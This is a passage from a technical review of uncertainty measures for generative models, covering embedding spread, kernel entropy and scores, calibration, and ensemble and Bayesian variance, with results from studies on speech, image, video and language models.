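The spread peaks at an error rate of $p = k/(k+1)$, where the right answer is as common as each wrong one. With four wrong answers, the spread keeps rising until the model is wrong 80% of the time. In this simplified setting, the spread rises with the error rate as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. That condition is an assumption about the model's competence that the sampled outputs can't confirm, and it fails if the model has learned one popular misconception.

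For embeddings of length 1, there is also a geometric argument. The variance and the squared bias are then not independent quantities, because more spread shortens $m_P$ and so changes its distance from $m_Q$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two means, the identity becomes

$$E\|u-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{(1-V_P)(1-V_Q)}\,\cos\varphi$$

With $V_Q$ and $\varphi$ fixed, more spread means more expected error whenever the angle $\varphi$ is below 90 degrees, and the increase is larger at smaller angles. Suppose $V_Q$ is zero and $V_P$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the model's average direction is exactly right, the expected squared distance rises by 0.108, from 0.103 to 0.211. If it is off by 60 degrees, the distance rises by only 0.054, from 1.051 to 1.106. Spread is therefore most informative when the model's average direction is roughly right.

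### When the model's outputs match the acceptable ones

If the model produces every acceptable output exactly as often as people would, its outputs and the reference outputs have the same mean and variance. A sampled output and a reference output are then, in effect, two independent samples from the model. Each has an expected squared distance of $V_P$ from the common mean, so the expected squared distance between them is exactly $2V_P$.

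This is the best case for the spread as a predictor of distance, but it shows a weakness in distance as a measure of error. Suppose the model answers the desert-animal question with "camel", "scorpion" and "fox" equally often, the acceptable answers have the same proportions, and any two different animals have a cosine of 0.5. The variance is 1/3 and the expected squared distance is 2/3, even though the model is never wrong, because it names a different animal from the reference answer two times out of three.

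Weather forecasters use a version of the same result to test their models. They compare the truth with the average of $N$ forecasts, which has a variance of $V_P/N$ instead of $V_P$, so a matched model should have an expected squared error of $\frac{N+1}{N}V_P$. With one forecast, this is again $2V_P$. *GenCast* (2023) and *FourCastNet 3* (2025), two papers on machine-learning weather models, both use this result to define a spread/skill ratio, which is the square root of $\frac{N+1}{N}V_P$, averaged over many forecasts, divided by the root-mean-square error of the forecast average. The ratio should be close to 1. A value below 1 suggests that the forecasts are too much alike, although *GenCast* warns that bias can make the ratio hard to interpret.

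A model can fail this test badly. *Using Probabilistic Machine Learning to Better Model Temporal Patterns in Parameterizations* (2022) compares several models on Lorenz 96, a simplified set of equations for the atmosphere, with 40 forecasts from each of 745 starting points. A generative adversarial network had the largest error and the smallest ratio of spread to error, so low spread would have been a misleading basis for choosing among the models.

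*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that passing the test does not prove a match either. By the identity, the expected squared distance for single outputs equals $2V_P$ whenever $V_P$ equals $V_Q$ plus the squared bias. For example, a model with a variance of 0.3 passes if the acceptable outputs have a variance of 0.1 and the squared bias is 0.2, even though the model's average is wrong and its variance is three times that of the acceptable outputs.

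#### Calibration on average

The factor of two can hold without a match on every input. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) uses a weaker condition called canonical calibration. A model meets this condition if, across each group of inputs for which it has the same output distribution, the acceptable outputs follow that distribution. The expected squared distance over each group is then still $2V_P$.

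Calibration of this kind can be useless for ranking. A model that ignores its input and always reproduces the overall mix of acceptable outputs is calibrated in this sense, but its spread is the same for every input. To be useful for ranking, the spread must also vary between inputs.

Gruber also proves an inequality for calibrated models. If the acceptable outputs of all inputs with the same predicted entropy are pooled, the pool's entropy is at least the predicted value. The same holds for any concave measure of variability. Gruber recommends using this as a cautious safety rule, since the true entropy exceeds a threshold whenever the predicted entropy does. But the true entropy here is that of the pool, not of a single input. Two questions with the certain answers "Paris" and "Oslo" each have zero entropy, but pooling them gives two different answers and therefore positive entropy. So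 the inequality doesn't establish how uncertain any one question is, and a low predicted entropy doesn't guarantee that the true entropy is low.

#### How much luck remains

Spread estimates only the expected error, so its correlation with the actual error stays below 1 even for a perfect ensemble, as *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) notes. The size of the gap depends on the number of dimensions in which outputs vary. Suppose the outputs follow a bell curve, and the variance differs between inputs with a standard deviation of half its mean. In one dimension, the correlation between the variance and a single squared error is 0.30, and it could not exceed 0.58 however much the variance differed between inputs. With 100 independent and equally variable dimensions, the correlation is 0.95, because the random variation in the squared errors averages out across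 dimensions.

Real embeddings are somewhere in between, since their dimensions are neither independent nor equally variable. A well-calibrated model can therefore show only a modest correlation between spread and error, particularly if a test scores one output per input. Averaging the error over several outputs and several reference outputs would remove some of the noise.

### Uncertainty as the smallest expected loss

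The identity explains what the variance contributes to the error, but it takes squared distance for granted. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start one step earlier, with the choice of a loss. Someone who wants an output from the model decides how bad it would be to receive $a$ when $u$ was the right output. The model's uncertainty is then the smallest loss that anyone could expect while taking the model's own distribution at face value:

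$$U = \min_a\, E\,[\,\mathrm{loss}(a,u)\,]$$

If the loss is the squared distance, the expected loss is $V_P + \|a - m_P\|^2$. It is smallest when $a$ equals $m_P$, where it equals the variance $V_P$. The variance of the embeddings is therefore the uncertainty of someone who measures loss by squared distance and may choose any point in the embedding space.

Other losses lead to other familiar measures. If the loss is 0 for an output with the same meaning as the right output and 1 otherwise, the uncertainty is 1 minus the share of outputs with the most common meaning. If the decision is a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right output, the uncertainty is the entropy.

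The set of allowed choices matters too. The mean embedding usually corresponds to no actual text or image. Consider again a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, with a cosine of 0.5 between them:

| What the user receives | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| The mean embedding | 0.16 |
| The commoner answer | 0.20 |
| One answer at random | 0.32 |

Wang and Holmes conclude that the uncertainty measure should match how the user obtains the output. For a random output, the measure is twice the variance, which ranks inputs the same way as the variance itself. For the more common answer, the measure is not a fixed multiple of the variance, so a system that returns its most typical answer could rank inputs somewhat differently.

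This account replaces the question of why variance is a good measure with two others. The first is whether squared embedding distance is the loss the user cares about. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is fully certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time. A loss that compares only the answers would be zero, but the embedding spread would be positive because the encoder also represents the supporting facts. Choosing an encoder is in effect choosing a loss, though few people think of it that way.

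The other question is whether the model's distribution is well calibrated. Wang and Holmes test this by grouping inputs with similar uncertainty and comparing the average loss in each group with the loss predicted from the model's own samples. The average difference is the calibration error.

The test used five question-answering datasets, with 1,000 questions from each and ten samples per question. The loss was a language model's judgement of whether two answers agreed, so the results concern the general idea rather than embedding distance in particular. The expected loss generally had a lower calibration error than two methods that ask the model how confident it is. The exception was TruthfulQA, a dataset built around falsehoods that people commonly repeat. This fits the calculation above, because samples can agree on a common falsehood.

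Calibration varied widely between models. In translation from English to Kurdish and Tamil, with similarity measured by the overlap of character sequences, the average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, if the predicted losses are all too low by the same factor, the calibration error can be large without affecting their ranking.

### Kernel entropy and the kernel score

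Gruber and Buettner's tests on images and speech use a more general form of the same geometry. A kernel $k$ gives the similarity of two outputs as a number. Examples are cosine similarity and the RBF kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Because a kernel behaves like an inner product, outputs have means, variances and distances in the space it defines, and the identity at the start of this section holds there too.

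The kernel entropy of a model is minus the average similarity of two independent outputs, $u$ and $u'$:

$$H_P = -E\,[k(u,u')]$$

The estimate of kernel entropy, $H_P$, is the negative of the average of $k$ over all pairs of different sampled outputs. For any kernel that gives every output a similarity of 1 with itself, the variance is $V_P = 1 + H_P$, so kernel entropy is the variance minus 1.

The kernel score measures how well the model's whole distribution $P$ fits a reference output $y$. Lower is better:

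$$S(P,y) = E\,[k(u,u')] - 2E\,[k(u,y)]$$

The first term penalises outputs for resembling each other, and the second rewards them for resembling the reference. Without the penalty, a model could get the best score by always producing one safe, typical output.

Averaged over the acceptable outputs, the score is

$$E\,[S(P,y)] = H_Q + \|m_P - m_Q\|^2$$

where $H_Q$ is the kernel entropy of the acceptable outputs. The squared bias is zero if the model matches them, and $H_Q$ then equals $H_P$. So the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model is its own kernel entropy, and inputs with more spread have worse scores.

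The expected squared distance was $V_P + V_Q$ plus the squared bias, but the kernel score has no $V_P$ term. Kernel entropy can therefore predict the kernel score only if $V_Q$ and the squared bias happen to vary along with $V_P$, which makes the kernel score a more demanding test than distance.

#### How the relation reverses

The score is $S(P,y) = -H_P - 2E[k(u,y)]$, so entropy enters with a minus sign. Suppose that, across inputs, the average similarity to the reference outputs changes by $b$ for each unit of entropy. The score then changes by $-1 - 2b$. For a calibrated model, $b = -1$, so the score rises by one unit for each unit of entropy. If $b$ is above $-0.5$, the score falls as entropy rises, so the two are negatively correlated.

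The expected squared distance changes by $-2b$, so it rises with the entropy for any $b$ below zero. Between -0.5 and 0, the two ways of measuring error disagree about the sign. These four inputs show what can happen:

| Input | Similarity among outputs | Similarity to references | Kernel entropy | Expected kernel score | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, matched | 0.90 | 0.90 | -0.90 | -0.90 | 0.20 |
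| B, matched | 0.60 | 0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | 0.80 |
| C, too narrow | 0.90 | 0.50 | -0.90 | -0.10 | 1.00 |
| D, slightly too narrow | 0.90 | 0.65 | -0.90 | -0.40 | 0.70 |

Of A and B, the one with more entropy also has more error on both measures. C has less entropy than B but more error on both, so the relation reverses. D also has less entropy than B. Its outputs are closer to the references than B's, but its kernel score is worse because they vary too little for how far they are from the references.

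The ranking reverses only if the model's outputs vary least on the inputs where it does worst. Outputs that vary too little on every input don't reverse it by themselves. If the model's variance were half that of the acceptable outputs on every input and its mean were right, the ranking would stay the same.

### Digits and speech gave opposite signs

Gruber and Buettner tested both possibilities on real generators. For images, they used diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. They drew twenty training sets of 60,000 handwritten digits each and trained one model on each set. Every model then generated 20 images per digit. They computed the kernel entropy from a single model's images, using an RBF kernel on raw pixels rather than embeddings. Across the ten digits, the entropy rose with the kernel score, with a correlation of about 0.95. This correlation persisted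 throughout training, and two other kernels gave similar results.

That is close to the result expected of a calibrated model, but kernel entropy gave little indication of which digits the model drew badly. Gruber and Buettner also computed the squared bias separately, under its usual name of squared maximum mean discrepancy, and kernel entropy tracked it much less well than it tracked the expected score. Variance between separately trained models did track the squared bias. Since the expected score is the squared bias plus $H_Q$, the entropy must mostly have tracked $H_Q$, which is how much genuine images of a digit differ from one another. Gruber and Buettner also note that kernel scores cannot be meaningfully compared between digits, because the best attainable score is different for each.

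In the thesis, Gruber interprets kernel entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The digit result supports that interpretation, but it gives weaker support for using the entropy to warn of low-quality outputs.

The speech experiment used Glow-TTS, a text-to-speech model. The training data came from 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud. At regular points during training, Gruber and Buettner generated ten waveforms for each of 100 test sentences and compared them with a Laplacian kernel, which resembles the RBF kernel but uses the sum of absolute differences. The entropy started very low, so the untrained model produced nearly the same waveform every time. It then grew until about 10,000 steps. After that, its correlation with the kernel score was again very strong, but negative, meaning the sentences with the least variation had the worst scores.

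Gruber and Buettner propose that the model produces too narrow a range of outputs for sentences it has fitted badly. Learning to speak a sentence includes learning how much its delivery can vary, so the outputs for a poorly learned sentence still have the narrow range of early training. Treating high spread as a warning here would have flagged the best sentences instead of the worst.

The correlation may be negative partly because of how the score is defined. If the waveforms for different sentences were all about equally similar to the real recordings, $b$ would be near zero, the score would fall almost one for one with the entropy, and the correlation could be close to -1. To separate the two explanations, one would need the average similarity to the recordings as well as the score.

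The kernel also measures the similarity of speech poorly. It compares raw waveforms moment by moment, after padding the shorter ones with silence, so two readings that sound identical can score as very different if one starts a few milliseconds late. An encoder trained on speech would probably give different similarities and might give a different sign.

Gruber and Buettner list the negative correlation among their limitations. Gruber later wrote in the thesis that entropy and kernel score had a strong *absolute* correlation, of at least 0.9. That is accurate, but an absolute correlation leaves out the sign, so readers can't tell that a user would have to act in opposite ways on the two tasks.

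### Newer tests on speech, images and video

There is now direct evidence that speech models vary their outputs too little. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers*, collected sentences that the same person had recorded more than once. They compared the spread of those recordings with the spread of three synthetic versions of each sentence, using the average cosine distance between embeddings from WavLM, a speech encoder. BELLE is their own model, and MELLE is an earlier one with nearly the same design. The table also gives the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, on a separate test set:

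| Speech | Training data | Spread (× 10⁻⁴) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | – | 46.7 | 2.15 |
| BELLE | Real and synthetic | 23.9 | 2.99 |
| MELLE | Real and synthetic | 21.3 | 3.83 |
| BELLE | Real only | 17.3 | 5.01 |
| MELLE | Real only | 10.4 | 8.76 |

Even the most varied model has about half the human spread. Some of the difference could come from changes in microphone or room between recording sessions, though Zhang and colleagues found that the distance reflects variation in duration, pitch and energy.

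Among these four models, more spread goes with fewer errors. This compares models, not sentences, but it agrees with the Glow-TTS experiment, in which the range of outputs widened as the model improved. The pattern doesn't hold for VALL-E, which was trained on a different collection and had about the same spread as the weaker BELLE model (17.4) but a much higher error rate (16.3%). At the least, these figures show that low spread can't be used to pick the better of two speech models.

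Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn where human readings of a sentence vary. BELLE predicts a variance for each short slice of sound. Over 2,185 sentences, that prediction had a median rank correlation of 0.18 with the actual variation between human readings of the same sentence. The correlation was about zero when they compared the prediction with readings of a different sentence. So the predicted variance follows real variation, but only weakly.

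The correlation was positive for another speech model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, generated speech for 200 difficult sentences with CosyVoice 2, which produces speech as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Sentences with higher average token entropy tended to have more character errors in a speech recogniser's transcript, with a rank correlation of 0.649. This test used a different type of model, measure of uncertainty and measure of error from the Glow-TTS test, so we can't tell which difference changed the sign. The error measure is a plausible cause, because a transcript reveals missing and garbled words but not a flat, repetitive delivery, which the kernel score would penalise.

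For video, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, used a measure much closer to embedding spread. A language model rewrote each prompt as ten more specific ones, and the video model Cosmos-Predict2 made ten videos from each. They fitted a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the one behind DCU, to the embeddings of the prompts and of the videos, and added up the entropies. When uncertainty was higher, the generated videos tended to be less similar to the real video that the prompt described. This relationship was statistically significant at the 99% level on Panda-70M, but only at 89.9% on VidGen-1M, below the usual 95% standard. These significance levels don't measure how strong the relationship is.

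Two choices in the study make the positive result less impressive. Mei and colleagues measured accuracy by the cosine similarity of embeddings from CLIP, an encoder for both images and text. They chose this measure from four candidates because only it correlated significantly with a human ranking of ten prompts by vagueness. That favours a measure that falls when prompts are vague, and their uncertainty score partly measures vagueness. They also compared each output with a single real video, though many different videos would fit a vague prompt. For such prompts $V_Q$ is large, and even a perfect model would score a low similarity.

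The most relevant result for spread alone comes from the videos made from one specific prompt. Among tasks where the rewritten prompts hardly differed, which largely removes the effect of vagueness, higher entropy between videos again went with lower similarity to the real video, at the 98.3% level on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M. The evidence on VidGen-1M remains thin.

Higher uncertainty has also mostly gone with worse outputs in image generators, though these studies didn't measure the spread of outputs sampled from one fixed model. *EMoE* (2025) measures disagreement between expert parts of one model on 40,000 prompts. When the prompts were split into four equal groups by disagreement, images matched their prompts less well in each higher group, although the differences were modest. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) examines a model that writes out its reasoning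 before it draws. An automatic judge gave images lower scores when the reasoning had higher token entropy. That analysis covers only cases in which the entropy of the image stage was stable across runs, so it isolates uncertainty in the text and doesn't test whether more varied images are worse. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the entropy of image embeddings to detect poor images, but it varies the model's parameters instead of sampling one fixed model.

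A positive relation is the more common result in these studies, but none of them gives a reason to expect it on a new task. The sign depends on how the model's range of outputs changes where its fit is poor, and on what counts as error. Both can be checked only with reference outputs or human ratings. A rough check of the sign needs fairly few rated inputs if the relation is strong enough. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 45 are enough to put the expected estimate two standard errors above zero, while a correlation of 0.1 requires roughly 400. The check should use the same encoder, temperature and measure of error as the intended application, since changing any of them could alter the result.

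## How does the spread relate to Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty?

Most of the measures so far take several outputs from one trained model with fixed parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Retraining the model on the same data from a different random start would give different parameters, and the new model might answer some questions differently. Samples from the first model give no information about these differences. Bayesian statistics treats the parameters as uncertain too, which adds a second source of spread.

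### A distribution over parameters

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over parameter settings $\theta$ before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)$$

The resulting distribution over settings is the *posterior*. Settings that explain the data well gain probability. Where the data are sparse, many settings remain plausible. To sample an output for an input $x$, one draws a setting from the posterior and then an output from the model with that setting.

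Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so researchers approximate it. In a *deep ensemble*, they train several models on the same task from different random starting parameters and treat the trained models as draws from the posterior. This requires one training run per model. Dropout at run time, which the two 2020 translation studies used, needs only one training run, because each random pattern of switched-off parts counts as a different setting of the parameters. The *Laplace approximation* also starts from one trained model. It places a bell curve around the trained parameters, with a width that depends on the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter moves, the curve is narrow in that direction. For a single parameter, the variance is 1 divided by the second derivative of the loss, so a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 0.25.

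### Spread within models and between models

For one input, let the model with parameters $\theta$ have embeddings with mean $m_\theta$ and variance $V_\theta$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m_\theta$ over the posterior. The law of total variance is

$$V_{\text{total}} = E_\theta[V_\theta] + E_\theta\|m_\theta - \bar m\|^2$$

The first term is the average spread within each model, and the second is the spread between the models' means. The proof works like the one for the expected error, with $u - \bar m$ split into $(u - m_\theta) + (m_\theta - \bar m)$. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) state the law for embeddings in *Mapping from Meaning*. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the version for a single label. If model $\theta$ gives the label probability $p_\theta$, the first term is the average of $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$ over the models, and the second is the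 variance of $p_\theta$.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, with embeddings at right angles:

| Population of models | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model answers A half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the models answer A 80% of the time, the rest B 80% of the time | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Half the models always answer A, the rest always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

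Sampling from one model estimates $V_\theta$ only at that model's parameters. In the first row, $V_\theta$ accounts for all of the spread. In the last row, $V_\theta$ is zero for every model, although a retrained model would give a different answer half the time.

Many papers call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic, but these labels are only loosely accurate. Suppose A is the only right answer and the training data never mention the subject. Every model may then have learned to answer A half the time and B half the time. The variance between models is zero, yet the uncertainty is epistemic because better training data would remove it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that ignores the context and predicts every token by its overall frequency. Such a model is perfectly calibrated,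 and an ensemble of them would agree completely, but none of them would use any of the information in the context.

This is why the spread of a single model's samples can reveal gaps in its knowledge. A language model learns to divide its probability among continuations when it cannot predict which is right, so its samples disagree. As with the desert animals, though, the disagreement alone does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a single model's token probabilities cannot separate the two kinds either.

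### Noise, bias and variance

Gruber and Buettner connect the variance between models to the expected error. For one fixed model, the expected kernel score was $H_Q$ plus the squared distance between the model's mean and the mean of the acceptable outputs, $m_Q$. Over many training runs the model's mean varies, and the squared distance splits in two:

$$E[S] = \underbrace{H_Q}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\|\bar m - m_Q\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E_\theta\|m_\theta - \bar m\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

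The noise comes from the variety of acceptable outputs, and the bias is the error left after averaging over all the models. The variance is the second term of the law of total variance. The first term, the spread within each model, is again missing from the score.

An ensemble reduces only the variance. If it produces each output by picking one of its $n$ members at random, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

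where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance between two members, which measures how far they deviate from the average in the same direction. Two independent members have a covariance of zero, so pooling them halves the variance. Two identical members give no improvement.

Gruber and Buettner calculate the gain for an image model when the ensemble members are snapshots of a single training run, taken after different epochs (passes through the training data). The variance was about 0.0052 and the covariance about 0.0049, which are close because late snapshots of one run are nearly the same model. The expected score therefore improves by $(1 - 1/n) \times 0.0003$, which is 0.00015 for two snapshots and never more than 0.0003, or 6% of the variance.

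#### Estimating the variance from outputs

The squared length of $m_\theta$ is the expected similarity of two outputs from the same model. The squared length of $\bar m$ is the expected similarity of two outputs from separately trained models. The variance between models is therefore the average similarity within models minus the average similarity between them. This is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ in the first row of the table above and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in the last row. Gruber and Buettner's estimator computes both averages from sampled outputs, so it works even for closed models. It leaves out comparisons of an output with itself.

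Sampling more outputs from each model cannot make up for having too few models. With two models from the last row, the estimate is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, however many outputs each produces. It is right on average, but it never equals the true value of 0.5. Gruber and Buettner recommend using at least ten models and sampling at least as many outputs from each as there are models.

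*Generative models uncertainty estimation* (Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same subtraction for a generator that simulates a particle detector. Half the average squared difference between two outputs of one generator gives the variance within it. The same calculation with outputs from different ensemble members gives the total variance, and subtracting the first from the second gives the part due to training. The paper proposes training another model to predict both quantities from the input, so users would not have to run the whole ensemble. In a test on particles outside the range of the training data, the estimated uncertainty grew with distance from that range, but in the most distant regions it was still too small, both for the ensemble and for a version with dropout.

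#### What the digit experiment showed

Gruber and Buettner trained twenty models to generate digits, each on its own training set. Across the ten digits, the variance between models correlated at about 0.95 with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the squared distance between the generated and genuine distributions. The correlation was just as strong for an ensemble trained on one shared dataset, which matters because developers rarely have twenty separate training sets.

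Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the variance is supposed to predict the squared discrepancy, which, averaged over training runs, is the bias plus the variance. When the bias is small, the average squared discrepancy and the variance are almost equal. That was probably the case here, since the bias reached its lowest level after about five epochs, while the variance kept falling until about the twentieth.

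Another of their experiments made the bias large by cutting the digit 0 to about 1% of each training set. After five epochs, the models began to fail on that digit. The error appeared only in the bias, while the variance between models continued to fall. All the models had the same gap in their data, so their outputs agreed even as they got worse.

### How much can an ensemble detect?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues study the same limitation in language models. They define epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which a model's prediction loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach, and split it into visible and invisible parts. Pooling the ensemble members' predictions removes the visible part, which reflects their disagreement and plays the role of variance. The invisible part, which plays the role of bias, remains because the members share it. They measure disagreement between next-token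 probabilities, not embeddings, so their figures apply to embedding spread only by analogy.

Both the disagreement between ensemble members and the error they share shrink as models grow, but the disagreement shrinks more slowly. For models trained on the web-text dataset C4, the disagreement fell as $N^{-0.162}$ and the shared error as $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the disagreement by 31% and the shared error by 42%. All six series of models showed this pattern, so larger ensemble members should disagree less, but their disagreement should reveal a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss.

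Cheap ensembles lose much of the disagreement. One way to save money is to train a single model part of the way and then continue it in several copies, each with the remaining data in a different order. From tests on small models that predict text byte by byte, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of disagreement lost when the copies separate after a fraction $f$ of training:

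$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\, f^{\,0.445}$$

Separating halfway through training loses about 63%, and separating with a tenth of it left loses about 82%. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, did worse still. Pairs of LoRA models disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully trained copies from the same starting point.

These results cast doubt on any method that explores only the neighbourhood of one trained model, including the Laplace approximation. This is an inference from the branched runs, since a Laplace approximation could in principle use a wider bell curve. But a wider curve would still be centred on one solution and would miss others that fit the data equally well.

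Forcing the ensemble members to differ does not help either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded members for disagreeing, disagreement rose, but each member became worse and the pool gained little. Anderlini and colleagues also reward their generators for being different, but reduce the reward to zero during training so that every generator finishes with the ordinary objective.

### Varying the parameters of an image generator

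*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* combines a Laplace approximation with embedding spread. The method gives each image its own score:

1. Draw random noise and generate the image with the trained model. This is the image that the user receives.
2. Draw five new settings of the parameters from the Laplace approximation.
3. Generate an image with each setting, starting from the same noise.
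4. Embed all six images with CLIP.
5. Compute the variance of the embeddings in each dimension, add a small constant, and take the entropy of a bell curve with those variances.

Only the network's last layer varies. In one of the two main models, that layer has about 14,000 of the 421 million parameters. The entropy in the last step is a log-determinant measure, so it depends heavily on the smallest variances.

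Fixing the noise removes the ordinary spread of sampled outputs, and if the sampler adds no randomness after the start, any remaining variation must come from the parameters. This remaining spread measures how much one image depends on the exact parameters, whereas the variance between models in the law of total variance measures how much the whole distribution for an input depends on them. Suppose one parameter setting turns half of all noise draws into image A and the rest into image B, while a second setting does the reverse. Both produce A half the time, so there is no variance between their means. But for any particular noise draw, one gives A and the other gives B, and if the two images' embeddings are at right angles, the spread is 0.5. Averaged over noise draws, the spread at fixed noise is never smaller than the variance between the means, and it can be much larger.

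To test the score, the researchers generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They assessed the selection with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and genuine images in an embedding space (lower is better). Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by genuine ones, and recall is the share of genuine images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. ADM and UViT are the two diffusion models:

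| Selection method | FID, ADM | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT (%) | Recall, UViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

BayesDiff, an earlier method, also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation but measures uncertainty in pixels. It hardly improved on random selection, and its scores mostly reflected whether the background was cluttered. The new method had the same problem when the researchers replaced the CLIP embeddings with pixels, so the choice of embedding matters at least as much here as the Bayesian method.

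The realism score is a non-Bayesian measure of how close an image's features are to those of real images, so it needs a reference set. It gave much better precision than generative uncertainty and a better FID on one of the two models. The two scores had a rank correlation of only -0.27 on UViT, and adding their rankings gave an FID of 7.60, better than either score alone. So the uncertainty score detects some poor images that the realism score misses.

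The selection improves FID but reduces variety, because it removes more images from classes with higher average uncertainty. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change in the mix of classes rather than from detecting bad images within a class. However, the images with the highest uncertainty scores did contain many visible defects, and the score also separated better images from worse ones within the two classes shown.

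The original image takes 50 evaluations of the network, and the five additional images take 250 more. Using a single additional image with 25 steps reduces the extra evaluations to 25. On ADM, this version had an FID of 10.36 and kept about four-fifths of the improvement over random selection.

### Varying the prompt

Users of a closed language model cannot change its parameters, but they can change the prompt. Cox and colleagues rewrite a question in several ways, sample answers to each version, and apply the law of total variance with the wording in place of $\theta$. The variance within a wording is then ordinary sampling spread, and the variance between wordings measures sensitivity to phrasing.

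They tested different ways of dividing twelve answers from GPT-3.5 among the wordings, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their vectors came from a graph of the similarities between answers, and not directly from an encoder. The AUROC of the total variance was:

| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
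| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, even six answers to six wordings (0.849) did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording, although someone has to produce the paraphrases. But splitting the variance into a part within wordings and a part between them added almost nothing. With four wordings, their AUROCs on TriviaQA were 0.869 and 0.870 respectively. The benefit came from sampling more widely, not from isolating an epistemic component.

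The split is also hard to interpret. With $n_s$ answers to each wording, the averages for each wording differ by chance, so even a model whose answers don't depend on wording appears to have a between-wording share of about $1/n_s$. Cox and colleagues use this as their baseline, which is 16.7% for two wordings with six answers each. On TriviaQA, the share was 34.0% for Llama 2 Base and 38.0% for Llama 2 Chat. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording.

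That comparison is flawed because their formula, to avoid dividing by zero, adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, which gives a question a share of 50% when all its answers agree. If the reported figures are averages over questions, unanimous answers to half the questions would raise 16.7% to about 33%. A chat model that repeats itself more often would therefore get a higher share even if it were no more sensitive to wording. With six wordings and two answers to each, where the baseline is also 50%, the shares were 52.8% for the base model and 53.5% for the chat model. The AUROCs are better evidence for their conclusion. Going from one wording to six raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881.

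The answers to a set of paraphrases all come from the same parameters, so they do not approximate a posterior over parameters. If half of all possible models always answered A and half always answered B, any one of them would give the same answer to every wording, and the variance between wordings would be zero even though the models' answers differ. Paraphrasing can detect knowledge that the model retrieves under one wording but not another.

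#### Weighted prompts

Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, give more weight to some instructions than to others. Their method, BayesPE, averages a model's output probabilities over several instructions with the same meaning and learns the weights from a small set of labelled examples. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the objective as a likelihood term plus an entropy term that discourages relying on one prompt. In the standard form of such an objective, the weights $w_i$ maximise

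$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

where $L_i$ is the log-probability of all the correct labels under prompt $i$. The solution is $w_i \propto e^{L_i}$, which is Bayes' rule for prompts that start out equally plausible.

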